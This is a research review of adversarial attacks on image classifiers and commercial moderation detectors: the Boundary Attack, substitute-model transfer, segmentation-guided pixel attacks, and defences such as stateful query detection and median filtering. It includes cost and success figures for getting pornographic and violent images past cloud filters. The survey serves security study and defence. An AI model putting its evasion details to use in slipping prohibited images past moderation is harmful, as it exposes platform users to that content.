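*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack, designed for an attacker who sees only the model's decision. The attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels, such as random noise, and gradually changes it to resemble the original.

In each round, the attacker first moves the picture a random step sideways, keeping it at the same distance from the original, and then a small step towards the original. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new picture, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. Over many rounds, the picture moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels and gets closer to the original.

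The attack adjusts its step size as it runs. Over a short enough distance, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens them. The search ends when even a tiny step towards the original image restores the correct label.

On ImageNet classifiers, the final changes were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks. On one of them, ResNet-50, the search took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, which would cost $1,800 at Google's price. Much of the search removed changes that nobody could see. Bhagoji and colleagues point to one of Brendel's examples that was fairly close to the original image after 1,229 queries, which would cost less than $2.

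Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They shrank the pictures to 100 × 100 pixels and ignored Clarifai's confidence scores. The attack succeeded if the service named a different brand or person, or none at all.

Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers. The mean squared error was as small as in the laboratory, around 10⁻⁷, for a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, but between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for most. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, as the size of these figures implies, the PSNR was about 70 decibels in the laboratory and 20 to 30 for most of the Clarifai pictures. The researchers noticed slight noise in some of these but thought most were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

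They show only five pictures for each model and don't explain the difference. One possible cause is that a commercial service accepts only whole-number colour values, while a laboratory attack can adjust them by fractions of a level. Neither model was designed to detect prohibited content, so the result doesn't show that Clarifai's moderation model was equally resistant. Bhagoji and colleagues fooled that model with little trouble, but their attack used the scores it returned.

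### Watching for near-duplicates

All these attacks send a service hundreds or thousands of versions of one picture. Chen and colleagues proposed that providers look for this pattern, an approach they call stateful detection because the service remembers earlier queries. A provider that can notice somebody making an adversarial example doesn't have to recognise the finished one, which had proved very difficult.

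In one defense proposed by researchers, a neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. The service compares these numbers with those from the same account's earlier queries and calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest. If the distance is too small, the service raises an alarm and cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary photographs would set off an alarm.

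The tests used pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and the attackers saw only the label. The attacks still succeeded every time, but they needed many accounts. The Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms in 14,720 queries and NES set off 6,377 in 325,200, which is about one alarm per 51 queries for both. The detection scheme needs 50 earlier pictures to compare against, so it caught nearly every account at the first opportunity.

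Chen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own defence by disguising each query to make successive pictures look less alike. The most effective disguise cut the alarms to 97 per adversarial example, with a success rate of 76%. They also considered an attacker who could predict alarms and avoid them by filling the history with unrelated pictures. If the service stored 10,000 queries per account, one adversarial example would cost about 1,500 dollars, against 20 dollars without the defence. Storing that history would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

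This detection method would be difficult to use in a moderation service. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have raised 100,000 false alarms in SafeSearch's first 100 million requests. The real rate might be higher, because forum users repost the same memes and videos contain long runs of similar frames. A forum sends all of these images through a single account, which the vendor could hardly cancel.

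Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, criticised the 2019 scheme on two other grounds. Its similarity network was hard to train for larger pictures, and the scheme cleared its memory after each alarm, so an attacker with many accounts could carry on. Their system, Blacklight, computes a fingerprint for each picture from a small set of hashes, which are short codes that reveal nothing about the original. Slightly different versions of a picture share most of their hashes, and matching is fast even among millions of stored fingerprints. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts and rejects those that match, so opening new accounts doesn't help.

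In tests on five attacks, Blacklight detected most within two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded. Under the same conditions, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the 2019 scheme.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed that these results did not hold against attacks that adapted to the defences. They tested four defences of this kind, including Blacklight and the 2019 scheme. The attacks' success rates rose from near zero to almost 100% on several image datasets, within what the researchers considered a practical number of queries. Any such defence has this weakness, because rejecting a query or closing an account reveals something about which pictures count as too similar. The researchers modified the defences in several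 ways, but the attacks still succeeded at high rates.

### Making the answers less useful

Another kind of defence accepts every query but makes the scores harder to learn from. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes one such method and compares it with five earlier defences on ordinary image classifiers, allowing attackers 1,000 queries per picture.

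Random logit scaling, one of the earlier defences, shows why such methods could be awkward for moderation. For each query, it multiplies the model's logits, the raw outputs that are then converted into probabilities, by a random number between 0.5 and 10. The top class never changes, so the defence doesn't affect customers who use only the verdict. But in a two-class model, a picture with an NSFW score of 0.8 could get anything from 0.67 to almost 1. MSDN Magazine described a workflow for Microsoft's service that accepted scores below 0.7 and flagged those above 0.9. Under that workflow, the same picture might pass on one upload and get flagged on the next.

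### Counting only the flagged queries

The costs so far treat all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for a social media site. Uploading a thousand harmless pictures there costs almost nothing, but a few uploads that the filter flags can cost the user an account. They propose a different formula:

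cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the small base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Based on Facebook's and Twitter's published rules, they guess that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

They then counted the flagged queries made by existing attacks that use only the model's decision. The target was an ImageNet classifier, and a query counted as flagged if the classifier gave it the picture's original label. RayS measures distance differently from the other four attacks, so its total is not directly comparable with theirs.

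| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries (median) | All queries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

Attacks of this kind tend to have about half of their queries flagged because of how they search. They probe the boundary in random directions, and where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the probes fall on the flagged side. When they measure the distance to the boundary, they usually use repeated halving, which also gets about half of its queries flagged.

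An attacker can approach the boundary in small steps from the side where images pass, so that only one query is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The paper's title refers to a similar puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Halving the range of floors is quick but breaks several eggs, so somebody with only one egg must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

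The rebuilt HopSkipJump made a third fewer flagged queries than the original but about 1,400 times as many ordinary ones. By the formula above, it costs less overall only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The rebuilt RayS did better, making less than half as many flagged queries as the original and about three times as many ordinary ones.

They also tested both versions of RayS on an unnamed commercial NSFW detector. The detector rates pictures from 1 ("highly unlikely" to contain adult content or nudity) to 5 ("highly likely"), and they counted 4 and 5 as flagged. To avoid collecting new sexual images, they used 200 ImageNet pictures that another NSFW classifier had flagged with high confidence.

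The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 levels. The rebuilt version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The changes were noticeable, with a PSNR of about 18 decibels, but Debenedetti and colleagues say the pictures remained recognisably NSFW. In the laboratory, similar numbers of flagged queries had been enough to reach changes of only 8 levels. The researchers suspect the commercial detector was harder to evade because it accepts only whole-number colour values.

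Facebook's published rules at the time restricted posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. An attacker who abandons each account after seven flagged pictures uses up 25 accounts for one successful picture with the original RayS and 12 with the rebuilt version.

### What the earlier attacks would really have cost

Some of the attacks that cost the least money use up many accounts. The method of Bhagoji and colleagues starts from the prohibited picture and lowers its score until it passes, so the service flags nearly every query. At seven flagged pictures per account, its 228 queries would use up about 33 accounts, although they cost only 55 cents at Clarifai. The Boundary Attack in the table above would cost 7 dollars at Google's price but use up 549 accounts. Bhagoji's method also can't work without the service's scores, which a social media site probably wouldn't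 show.

The dollar estimates still hold for an attacker who queries the vendor directly, because a moderation API is meant to receive prohibited pictures and doesn't punish customers for sending them. Bhagoji and colleagues warned that an attacker could pose as a customer, prepare a picture and then use it against any site that relies on the same service. The site would receive only the finished picture. But the attacker has to know which vendor the site uses and hope that the site uses the same model version and threshold, and doesn't resize or recompress the picture before checking it. Query monitoring is most useful during this preparation, because the vendor receives every query.

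Debenedetti and colleagues note that attacks computed entirely on another model avoid flagged queries, although they succeed less often. An attacker who trains that model on the service's answers still makes flagged queries, because the training pictures must include some that the service blocks.

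## Perturbations computed on a substitute model

An attacker can avoid most queries to the service by computing the perturbation on a substitute model. The attacker chooses or trains the substitute, alters the picture until the substitute misclassifies it, and submits only the finished picture in the hope that the service misclassifies it too.

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers reported that images with perturbations computed on a substitute model fooled commercially hosted models up to 97% of the time. The images showed handwritten digits, cats and other everyday subjects. Later studies under less favourable conditions found much lower rates.

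### The projected gradient step

The attacker has the substitute's parameters and can calculate its exact gradient without any queries. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small sign-of-the-gradient step and limits the total change:

Xₜ₊₁ = Π[Xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L at Xₜ)]

Here Xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the substitute's answer gets worse. The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a value of 100 can rise to 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

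### Why different models make the same mistake

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so the tiny change that harms one network most should barely affect the others. Their decision boundaries were much more alike. Each network labelled a photograph of an anemone fish correctly only within a limited region around the original image, and the five regions largely overlapped, so a large enough change took the image outside all of them. Three of the networks, which shared a basic design, also made the same first mistake, labelling the fish an orange.

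This fits another of their results. Very small perturbations fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly, while larger ones transferred well.

The training data may explain why the boundaries are similar. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* cites a 2019 proposal that networks rely on patterns that predict a dataset's labels but are easy to disrupt. Two networks trained on similar pictures would learn many of the same patterns, whatever their architecture, so one perturbation could mislead both. However, the survey describes the reasons for transfer as unknown.

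### Amazon and Google models trained on the researchers' data

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained their substitutes on the target's answers. They began by asking the target to label 100 pictures of handwritten digits, and trained a first substitute on these labels. They then made a slightly altered copy of each picture, changed in the direction that shifted the substitute's answer fastest, and asked the target to label the copies too. This concentrated the queries where they were most useful for approximating the target's decision boundary. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 800 pictures after three rounds.

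With 800 queries, the resulting perturbations fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of 10,000 digits and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. With 6,400 queries, the best rates were about 97% for both models. The two models misread about 8% of unaltered digits, but excluding those digits would lower the 800-query rates by at most one percentage point.

Papernot and colleagues attacked models that Amazon's and Google's software had automatically trained on MNIST, a standard collection of digits the researchers had uploaded, rather than the companies' own image recognition models. They knew exactly what data Google's model was trained on, but not how the model worked. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this Google product, the Prediction API, was a different service from Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data. Amazon's model was also an easy target because it used logistic regression,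 which adds up weighted pixel values and has none of the layers of a deep network.

Another experiment showed that an attacker can manage without the original training pictures when the task is as simple as telling ten digits apart. The researchers attacked a digit model hosted by MetaMind, a company that ran deep networks for customers, starting from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Their substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet its perturbations fooled MetaMind's model 78.72% of the time. Perturbations from a substitute that started from MNIST digits succeeded 84.24% of the time. The changes were large, though, at up to 30% of the full brightness range, or about 76 levels out of 255.

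Substitutes also got around adversarial training, a defence that had seemed to work. Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit model on adversarial examples with changes of up to 15% of the pixel range. A white-box attack with changes of 30% fooled it 10% of the time, but examples from a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. The training had made the model's own gradients a poor guide to its decision boundary, and the substitute's were better. Training on examples with changes of 30% cut the substitute's success rate to 1.3%.

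### Several substitutes at once

Liu and colleagues never queried the target while preparing their pictures. They reasoned that a perturbation that fools several models is more likely to fool another, so they computed it on an ensemble. To get a chosen wrong label, they minimised

−log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the chosen label and wᵢ is that network's weight. They weighted all the networks equally.

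Using an ensemble made the most difference to targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model returns the label the attacker chose. Perturbations computed on a single network made another network return that label for at most 4% of pictures, compared with 11% to 46% when they were computed on four networks and tested on a fifth.

They then tried Clarifai's general labelling service, whose training data and architecture they did not know. It labelled their 100 original photographs correctly. They also submitted 400 altered versions, half of them targeted. Most of the untargeted versions fooled the service, but the paper gives no exact rate. The table shows the results for the targeted versions, with the PSNR calculated from the average distortion.

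| Substitute | PSNR | Labels irrelevant to the original | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network (VGG-16) | 20.7 dB | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 18.4 dB | 76% | 18% |

In one success, Clarifai labelled a pug "sea seal" when the target was "sea lion". The researchers judged all these matches themselves, using what they call a subjective measure. The ensemble's pictures were also more distorted, which may explain some of the rise from 57% to 76%. The extra distortion is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because greater distortion had not helped single-network attacks produce the chosen label in the laboratory.

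The untargeted results are more relevant to moderation. But the networks in the ensemble were all trained to recognise ImageNet's everyday categories, not pornography.

### Two queries per cat

Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, reused the 100 cat pictures and four services from the study of simple transformations. The substitute was ResNet-152, a deep network already trained on ImageNet. Goodman retrained only its last layer, using the services' labels for the pictures to be attacked. The loss had two parts:

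L = class loss + β · ‖f(X*) − f(X)‖

The first part of the loss, the class loss, compares the highest score among the wrong labels with the score of the right one. The second part measures how much the perturbation has changed the output of the last feature layer, which responds to things like eyes and noses. Goodman assumed that many commercial services were built on the same few open networks and adapted to new labels. Disrupting the shared features should then harm all of these services, whatever labels they use.

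The method took two queries per picture, apparently one for the original label and one to test the result. Goodman's abstract gives a success rate of "over 90%" across the services, but the conclusion gives "almost 90%". The rates for each service appear only in a graph. Microsoft's service had failed to recognise some of the original cats, so a 90% rate there could mean that the attack changed the labels of only 83% of the cats the service had recognised. The feature term raised the success rate at every service, but it also lowered the PSNR, so larger changes to the pixels may explain part of the gain.

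In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues found much lower rates in a larger test. They combined substitutes, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks. In object labelling, the average misclassification rates were 23.2% at Google, 19.3% at Baidu, 7.1% at Amazon and 6.4% at Alibaba.

These averages include weak attacks, but the best algorithms added only about eight percentage points to the reference method's rate. The definition of success probably matters more. Goodman counted an attack as successful if "cat" was no longer the top label, whereas Mao and colleagues required every label that fitted the original object to disappear or fall below a confidence threshold. The stricter rule is closer to what evading moderation requires. Goodman also had the advantage of training the substitute on the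 pictures to be attacked.

### A talk about pornography detectors

Goodman and Hao presented "Transferability of adversarial examples to attack real world porn images detection service" at HITB CyberWeek, a security conference, in 2019. Goodman's 2020 paper lists the talk among its references but reports none of its results. Little else about the talk seems to be public, so it is unclear which detectors they attacked, how many pictures they used or how often they succeeded.

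Better-documented talks from the same period don't supply the missing information. DEF CON's *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2019) records a presentation on general image classifiers, given in China that May. The slides in Black Hat's *Attacking And Defending Machine Learning Applications Of Public Cloud* (2020) describe the experiment with the 100 cat images.

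Goodman is pessimistic about transfer attacks on filters for prohibited content, arguing that such attacks depend on a good supply of open models and that there were too few for pornography and violence. This was a fair objection to ensembles, which need more than Yahoo's open model. It is weaker against Goodman's own method, which needs a general network and some labelled pictures. Neither that method nor Papernot's needs a ready-made pornography detector.

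More substitute models have become available. In a 2026 paper, Alecci and colleagues mention an NSFW detector from the open-data group LAION and two open models for judging unsafe images, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, but warn that an attacker may still lack a substitute that closely matches a commercial service.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression can also remove a computed perturbation before the image reaches the target model. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds a pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of 20, an original value of 43 and a perturbed value of 49 both become 40, and the perturbation is lost. A stronger perturbation that raises the value to 52 survives, because 52 rounds to 60.

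Goodman cites a 2016 experiment in which Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG compression reversed small perturbations but not larger ones. Resizing can have a similar effect. When software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each square of four pixels, two changes of +8 and two of −8 within a square cancel out. Xie and colleagues, whom Goodman also cites, resized and shifted pictures at random before classifying them. Adversarial examples made for one random arrangement rarely worked on another, especially if an attacker had computed them in many steps.

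Many websites compress and resize uploads, which may incidentally remove some perturbations. An evader can respond with a stronger, more visible perturbation. Goodman sent the altered cat images directly to the services, so the reported success rate doesn't show how many would still have fooled them after a website's processing.

### When the substitute doesn't match

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) were trying to test large companies' services but did not know how to build a suitable substitute model, because they could only guess at the target's training data, architecture and class balance (the share of training pictures in each class). In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they therefore measured how much each kind of wrong guess reduces an attack's success.

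One study used 72 models, each trained on one of three two-way choices: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. The models differed in the search engine that supplied their pictures (Bing or Google), in architecture (AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11) and in class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80. With seven computed attacks and six simple transformations, this gave 12,960 tests. The attacks used only pictures that the model had classified correctly.

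The most important factor was whether the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. Computed attacks worked much better when it did, and most were close to useless otherwise. The perturbations were not especially faint, since the researchers accepted an average structural similarity (SSIM) to the original images as low as 0.4. The best attack, TI-FGSM, was the only one designed to transfer between models. It searches for perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly.

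Liu and colleagues had found far better transfer between architectures. One possible reason for the difference is the number of classes. An ImageNet network can assign an image any of 999 wrong labels, while a model that separates cats from dogs can assign only one. A detector that separates pornography from everything else is more like the cat-and-dog model.

When only 20% of the target's training pictures belonged to one class, attackers could easily make pictures from that class pass as the other, but the reverse was extremely hard. If a vendor trained its detector mostly on harmless pictures, prohibited ones would therefore be easier to pass off as harmless. However, vendors can balance their training data, and they rarely publish the proportions. The source of the pictures had a smaller effect than class balance, and this effect was clearer for men and women than for cats and dogs.

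*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 240 models and about 130,000 tests. It added nine kinds of adversarial training, in which a model also learns from altered pictures. Two standard computed attacks, BIM and RFGSM, succeeded less than 5% of the time in 24% of their tests. Random black squares and blur sometimes did better than computed attacks.

Adversarial training helped most against strong attacks. The best method cut their success rate by up to 97% on bicycles and motorbikes. But in about a fifth of all comparisons, the adversarially trained model was easier to fool than the ordinary one. Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved attacks that had rarely worked on the ordinary model, so the practical harm was usually small.

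Marchiori and colleagues say that the failures were concentrated where the substitute and target differed. The two worst cases, in which at least architecture and balance differed, account for 61% of the failures. But those cases make up half of all possible pairings of substitute and target, so the failures are less concentrated than the 61% suggests.

### The cost of a failed attempt

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that average success rates are the wrong measure, because an attacker needs to know whether one particular example will work. Its experiments suggest that nobody can predict this without knowing the target's parameters. Since a failed attack can have serious consequences, the paper concludes that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems.

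The argument is less convincing for moderation, where a failed attempt may use up only part of an account's allowance of flagged pictures. If a spammer's pictures transfer at 6.4%, the lowest average that Mao and colleagues measured for object labels, the service would flag about 15 pictures for each one it passed. At seven flagged pictures per account, that would use up about two accounts, compared with 12 for the most efficient query attack on the commercial NSFW detector. A spammer with a thousand interchangeable pictures could accept that rate, but someone who needs to post one particular photograph could not rely on it, because further attempts with the same substitute may fail for the same reason as the first.

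## Five cloud platforms' detectors of pornography, violence and politicians, 2019

Li and colleagues tested whether noise would get prohibited pictures past detectors run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba, a question that the experiments with cats, teapots and street scenes had left open. They released the study in January 2019 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2021. The abstract gives a success rate of about 100% for ordinary image processing and over 90% for attacks aimed at the subject of the picture. But results varied widely within both categories, and some edits hardly ever fooled some of the detectors.

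### What the services caught before any attack

Li and colleagues used 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians. A politician detector looks for the faces of particular people, so it is closer to face recognition than to a nudity filter. An attack on it succeeds if viewers can still recognise the politician but the service no longer does.

Before the attacks, the researchers submitted the unaltered images to each service and kept only those it flagged. Microsoft's Azure flagged only 54 of the 100 pornographic images. Google flagged only 30 of the 100 violent ones, and Baidu flagged 32.

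Part of the shortfall may come from different definitions. Google, for example, does not treat a plain picture of a gun as violence, so a researcher and a vendor can classify the same picture differently without either being careless. But a site that relied on Azure would have published 46 of the 100 pornographic images even without an attack.

Uneven baselines also make the services hard to compare. Each was attacked with a different set of pictures, so a service that catches more to begin with can look easier to fool. For example, a strict service might flag 90 images, 30 blatant and 60 borderline, while a lax one flags only the 30 blatant ones. If an edit gets every borderline image but no blatant one through, its success rate is 67% against the strict service and zero against the lax one, although both still block the same 30 images.

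The small sets matter too. With 30 images, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Finding the person first

Li and colleagues devised four attacks. One applies ordinary image processing to the whole picture: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, brightness adjustment, greyscale conversion, or binarization, which turns every pixel black or white.

The other three begin with semantic segmentation. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a class, such as "person" or "background", which outlines the person. The attacker can run it on a private computer without querying the service. The network only has to find the part of the picture that the service's decision probably depends on, whereas a substitute model has to imitate the service and classify the picture as pornographic or not.

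Limiting the search to pixels that show the person narrows it considerably. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the person fills a quarter of the image, 12,544 remain, and the attacker no longer uses three out of four trials on the background.

The approach assumes that the person is the important part of the image, which is reasonable for pornography and politicians. But in violent images the evidence may be a weapon, a fire or blood on the ground. Li and colleagues tested only violent images that contained people, so their results don't show how well the attacks would work on a picture of an explosion or of a weapon by itself.

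### Scattered pixels and local search

Two of the guided attacks adapt methods from *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016). The two Samsung researchers tested whether changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify a picture. A few attempts with randomly chosen pixels were often enough on small pictures, but larger ones required changing a random set of about 50 pixels.

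This scattered-pixel attack needs only the network's label, because the attacker alters some pixels and checks whether the label changes. Its weakness is that the altered values can fall outside the permitted range. A network in a laboratory can process a pixel far brighter than white, but an image file sent to a commercial service can't contain one.

Local search gets by with weaker changes because it chooses the pixels more carefully:

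1. Alter a few candidate pixels, and measure how far each change lowers the score of the correct label.
2. Keep the changes that lower it most.
3. Look for the next candidates close to the pixels just changed, and repeat until the label changes.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe this search as an implicit estimate of the gradient. The attacker never calculates the gradient for the whole picture, but the search tends to find the pixels where it is steep. On ImageNet photographs, the search changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average, or about 250 out of 50,176.

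They also defined a stricter kind of success, in which the correct label must drop out of the network's top k predictions. This suits moderation better than the usual rule because customers look for a label anywhere in the list.

Li and colleagues added the outline of the person to both methods, so that the pixels to change are chosen from the subject instead of the whole frame. This makes scattered changes more likely to land somewhere important, although they are no better informed than before.

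### A boundary search inside the outline

The fourth attack adapts the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already passes and moves it towards the original. Brendel and colleagues let the search alter the whole image, but with segmentation the attacker can limit it to the person. If the person again fills a quarter of the frame, the search adjusts 37,632 colour values instead of 150,528.

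A boundary search can change nearly every pixel of the person slightly, which gives a large L₀ and a small L∞. Local search leaves a few conspicuous specks on an otherwise untouched picture. It also needs a score to guide it, while a boundary search can work from verdicts alone.

### Thirty-eight pixels on Baidu

Baidu's violence detector was among the easiest targets. It failed on all 32 retained images after changes to an average of 38 of 50,176 pixels (0.08%) and about 200 queries per image. At Baidu's listed price of $0.17 per 1,000 queries, attacking one image cost about three cents.

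The damage to such a picture is small however strong the changes are. In the worst case, all three colour values of the 38 pixels move by the full 255 levels. The PSNR then simplifies to

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(50,176 / 38) ≈ 31.2 decibels

Any milder change gives a higher value, so a picture with 38 altered pixels is always within or above the usual range of 20 to 40 decibels. Salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 5%, the weakest that Hosseini and colleagues tried on Google's labels, alters about 7,000 pixels in a picture of this size. A viewer might notice the 38 specks but would easily recognise the scene.

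A result of 32 out of 32 is strong evidence that the detector was fragile, but with so few pictures, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The result applies only to violent pictures that Baidu could recognise in the first place.

Google's violence detector was far more resistant to scattered pixels, but the paper gives the attack's success rate as 8% in a table and zero in a figure caption. Neither figure is easy to confirm, because two successes among Google's 30 images would be 7% and three would be 10%. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion, since even zero successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. With either figure, the abstract's "over 90%" cannot describe every guided attack on every service.

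Google's coarse answers may explain less of this result than they seem to. They would hamper a local search, but the scattered-pixel attack in its original form needs only a label. The detector may instead have been less sensitive to isolated pixels.

### What the 100% for image processing counts

The abstract's figure of about 100% depends on edits whose strength the attacker can adjust. Salt-and-pepper noise and brightening reach it once they are strong enough, but enough of either destroys the picture. Adding 128 levels of brightness, for example, turns every value of 127 or more into the maximum of 255, so the lighter half of the range becomes featureless.

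As in the labelling studies, the useful measure is how strong the edit must be before it works. A detector that stops flagging an image at a noise density of 3% has a serious problem, but one that stops only at 60% may be right because the noise has hidden the content. If the attacker can keep adding noise until the detector fails, the attack's success rate would be 100% against both.

Greyscale conversion has no adjustable strength, so its success rate is easier to interpret. It fooled the pornography detectors between 0 and 22% of the time, depending on the service. Even the most easily fooled detector flagged at least 78% of its retained images in greyscale, so these detectors cannot have relied mainly on skin colour. Gaussian noise succeeded between 2% and 56% of the time.

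| Edit, on the pornography detectors | Success rate | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise, brightness | About 100% | Reached once the edit is strong enough |
| Gaussian noise | 2–56% | Depends heavily on the service |
| Conversion to grey | 0–22% | One fixed edit with no setting to raise |

These results partly answer a question that the labelling studies could not, which is whether a detector for one kind of content is harder to fool than a labelling service. Goodman and Wei had found that Gaussian noise displaced the label "cat" almost every time at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. On pornography, the same kind of noise failed at least 44% of the time on every platform that Li and colleagues tested. The strength of the noise and the services differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure, but it is consistent with detectors being harder to fool.

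The results do not show that the pornography detectors were robust. An attacker can try several edits and needs only one to work, so the most damaging edit on a service matters more than the average. But if the attacker has to add very heavy noise, fewer people will want to look at the picture.

### A filter that saved Amazon and not Azure

Hosseini and colleagues had proposed filtering out noise before classification, and Li and colleagues tried this on the moderation services. A median filter cut the success rate of salt-and-pepper noise against Amazon's pornography detector from 100% to 8%, but the rate against Azure's stayed at 100%.

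One possible explanation is the filter's arithmetic. In a smooth part of a picture, the nine original values in a 3 × 3 pixel window are nearly equal. The filter keeps the middle value, which is wrong only if noise makes at least five of the nine fully dark or at least five fully bright. If the noise hits each value independently, this happens as follows.

| Noise density | Values still wrong after one 3 × 3 median filter |
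|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007% |
| 30% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.8% |
| 70% | 34% |

The filter works almost perfectly against light noise, but its performance drops quickly as the noise increases. If a service fails only under heavy noise, the pictures that fool it keep more specks after filtering. The table also shows why a filter does not fully protect Amazon's service. An attacker who knows about the filter can add more noise, although this also makes the picture harder for people to recognise.

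Smoothing can also cause errors, because it removes fine detail along with the specks. The Baidu security researchers who presented at Black Hat in 2020 tested Inception-v3 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It correctly labelled 77% of the originals, 52% after Gaussian noise and only 20% after Gaussian blur. A moderation model equally sensitive to blur might misclassify a filtered picture even if the filter had removed every speck.

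Filtering the unaltered pictures and counting how many Azure still flags would show whether the filter or the remaining noise caused the misses. If Azure missed these pictures too, the filter would be the cause.

Azure's percentages in the filter test fit a set of 50 images, although Azure had flagged 54. A difference of four images would not alter the contrast with Amazon.

Median filtering should work especially well on scattered pixels, because a single altered value in a window of nine never becomes the median. Changes made by local search are harder to filter out, because it picks new pixels near those it has already changed, and a cluster of five or more can fill most of a window and survive.

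The team at Black Hat recommended combining filtering with training on altered pictures, as Goodman and Wei had done. Their own filters were much wider than 3 × 3. The median filter covered 11 × 11 pixels and the Gaussian 29 × 29, which removes a good deal of detail from a 224 × 224 picture. A model trained only on sharp photographs would probably do badly on filtered pictures, so a vendor would have to change the training and the filter together.

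### Rounded scores and query limits

Li and colleagues also considered rounding the confidence scores or limiting the number of queries to give attackers less information, but neither offered much protection.

Rounding the scores does nothing against image processing or a boundary search that relies on verdicts, because both need to know only whether the picture has passed. It may also fail against local search, where individual steps can be too large for rounding to hide. If an attacker lowers a score from nearly 1 to below 0.5 by changing 38 pixels, each pixel lowers it by about 0.013 on average. A score rounded to two decimal places moves in steps of 0.01, so most of the useful changes would still show.

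Bhagoji and colleagues had found rounding more effective in the laboratory, possibly because their attack estimated slopes from faint changes, whose effect on the score rounding can easily erase. Local search can instead make one strong change at a time. Coarser rounding would hide the effect of these changes too, but customers would lose the fine thresholds they use to decide which pictures to send to a human reviewer.

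It is hard to set a query limit that stops an attack needing only 200 queries without also blocking honest customers. A modest forum may check more than 200 pictures in an hour, and an attacker who reaches the limit can wait a day or open a second account. The noise attacks need even fewer queries. The limits in force at the time did not stop any of the experiments, which all fitted within the vendors' free quotas.

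Limits have more effect on a social media site, where an attacker can lose an account over flagged pictures. The site would flag nearly all of local search's 200 queries, so at seven per account, the attacker would need about 29 accounts per picture. Harmless uploads faced much looser limits. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a Facebook user could upload 1,000 images in one album.

An attacker can exploit this difference to a limited extent by replacing flagged queries with harmless ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some attacks designed to avoid flags make millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a site also caps daily posts, the attacker needs new accounts for the harmless queries too. A cap therefore works much better against attacks that make huge numbers of queries than against one that finishes in 200.

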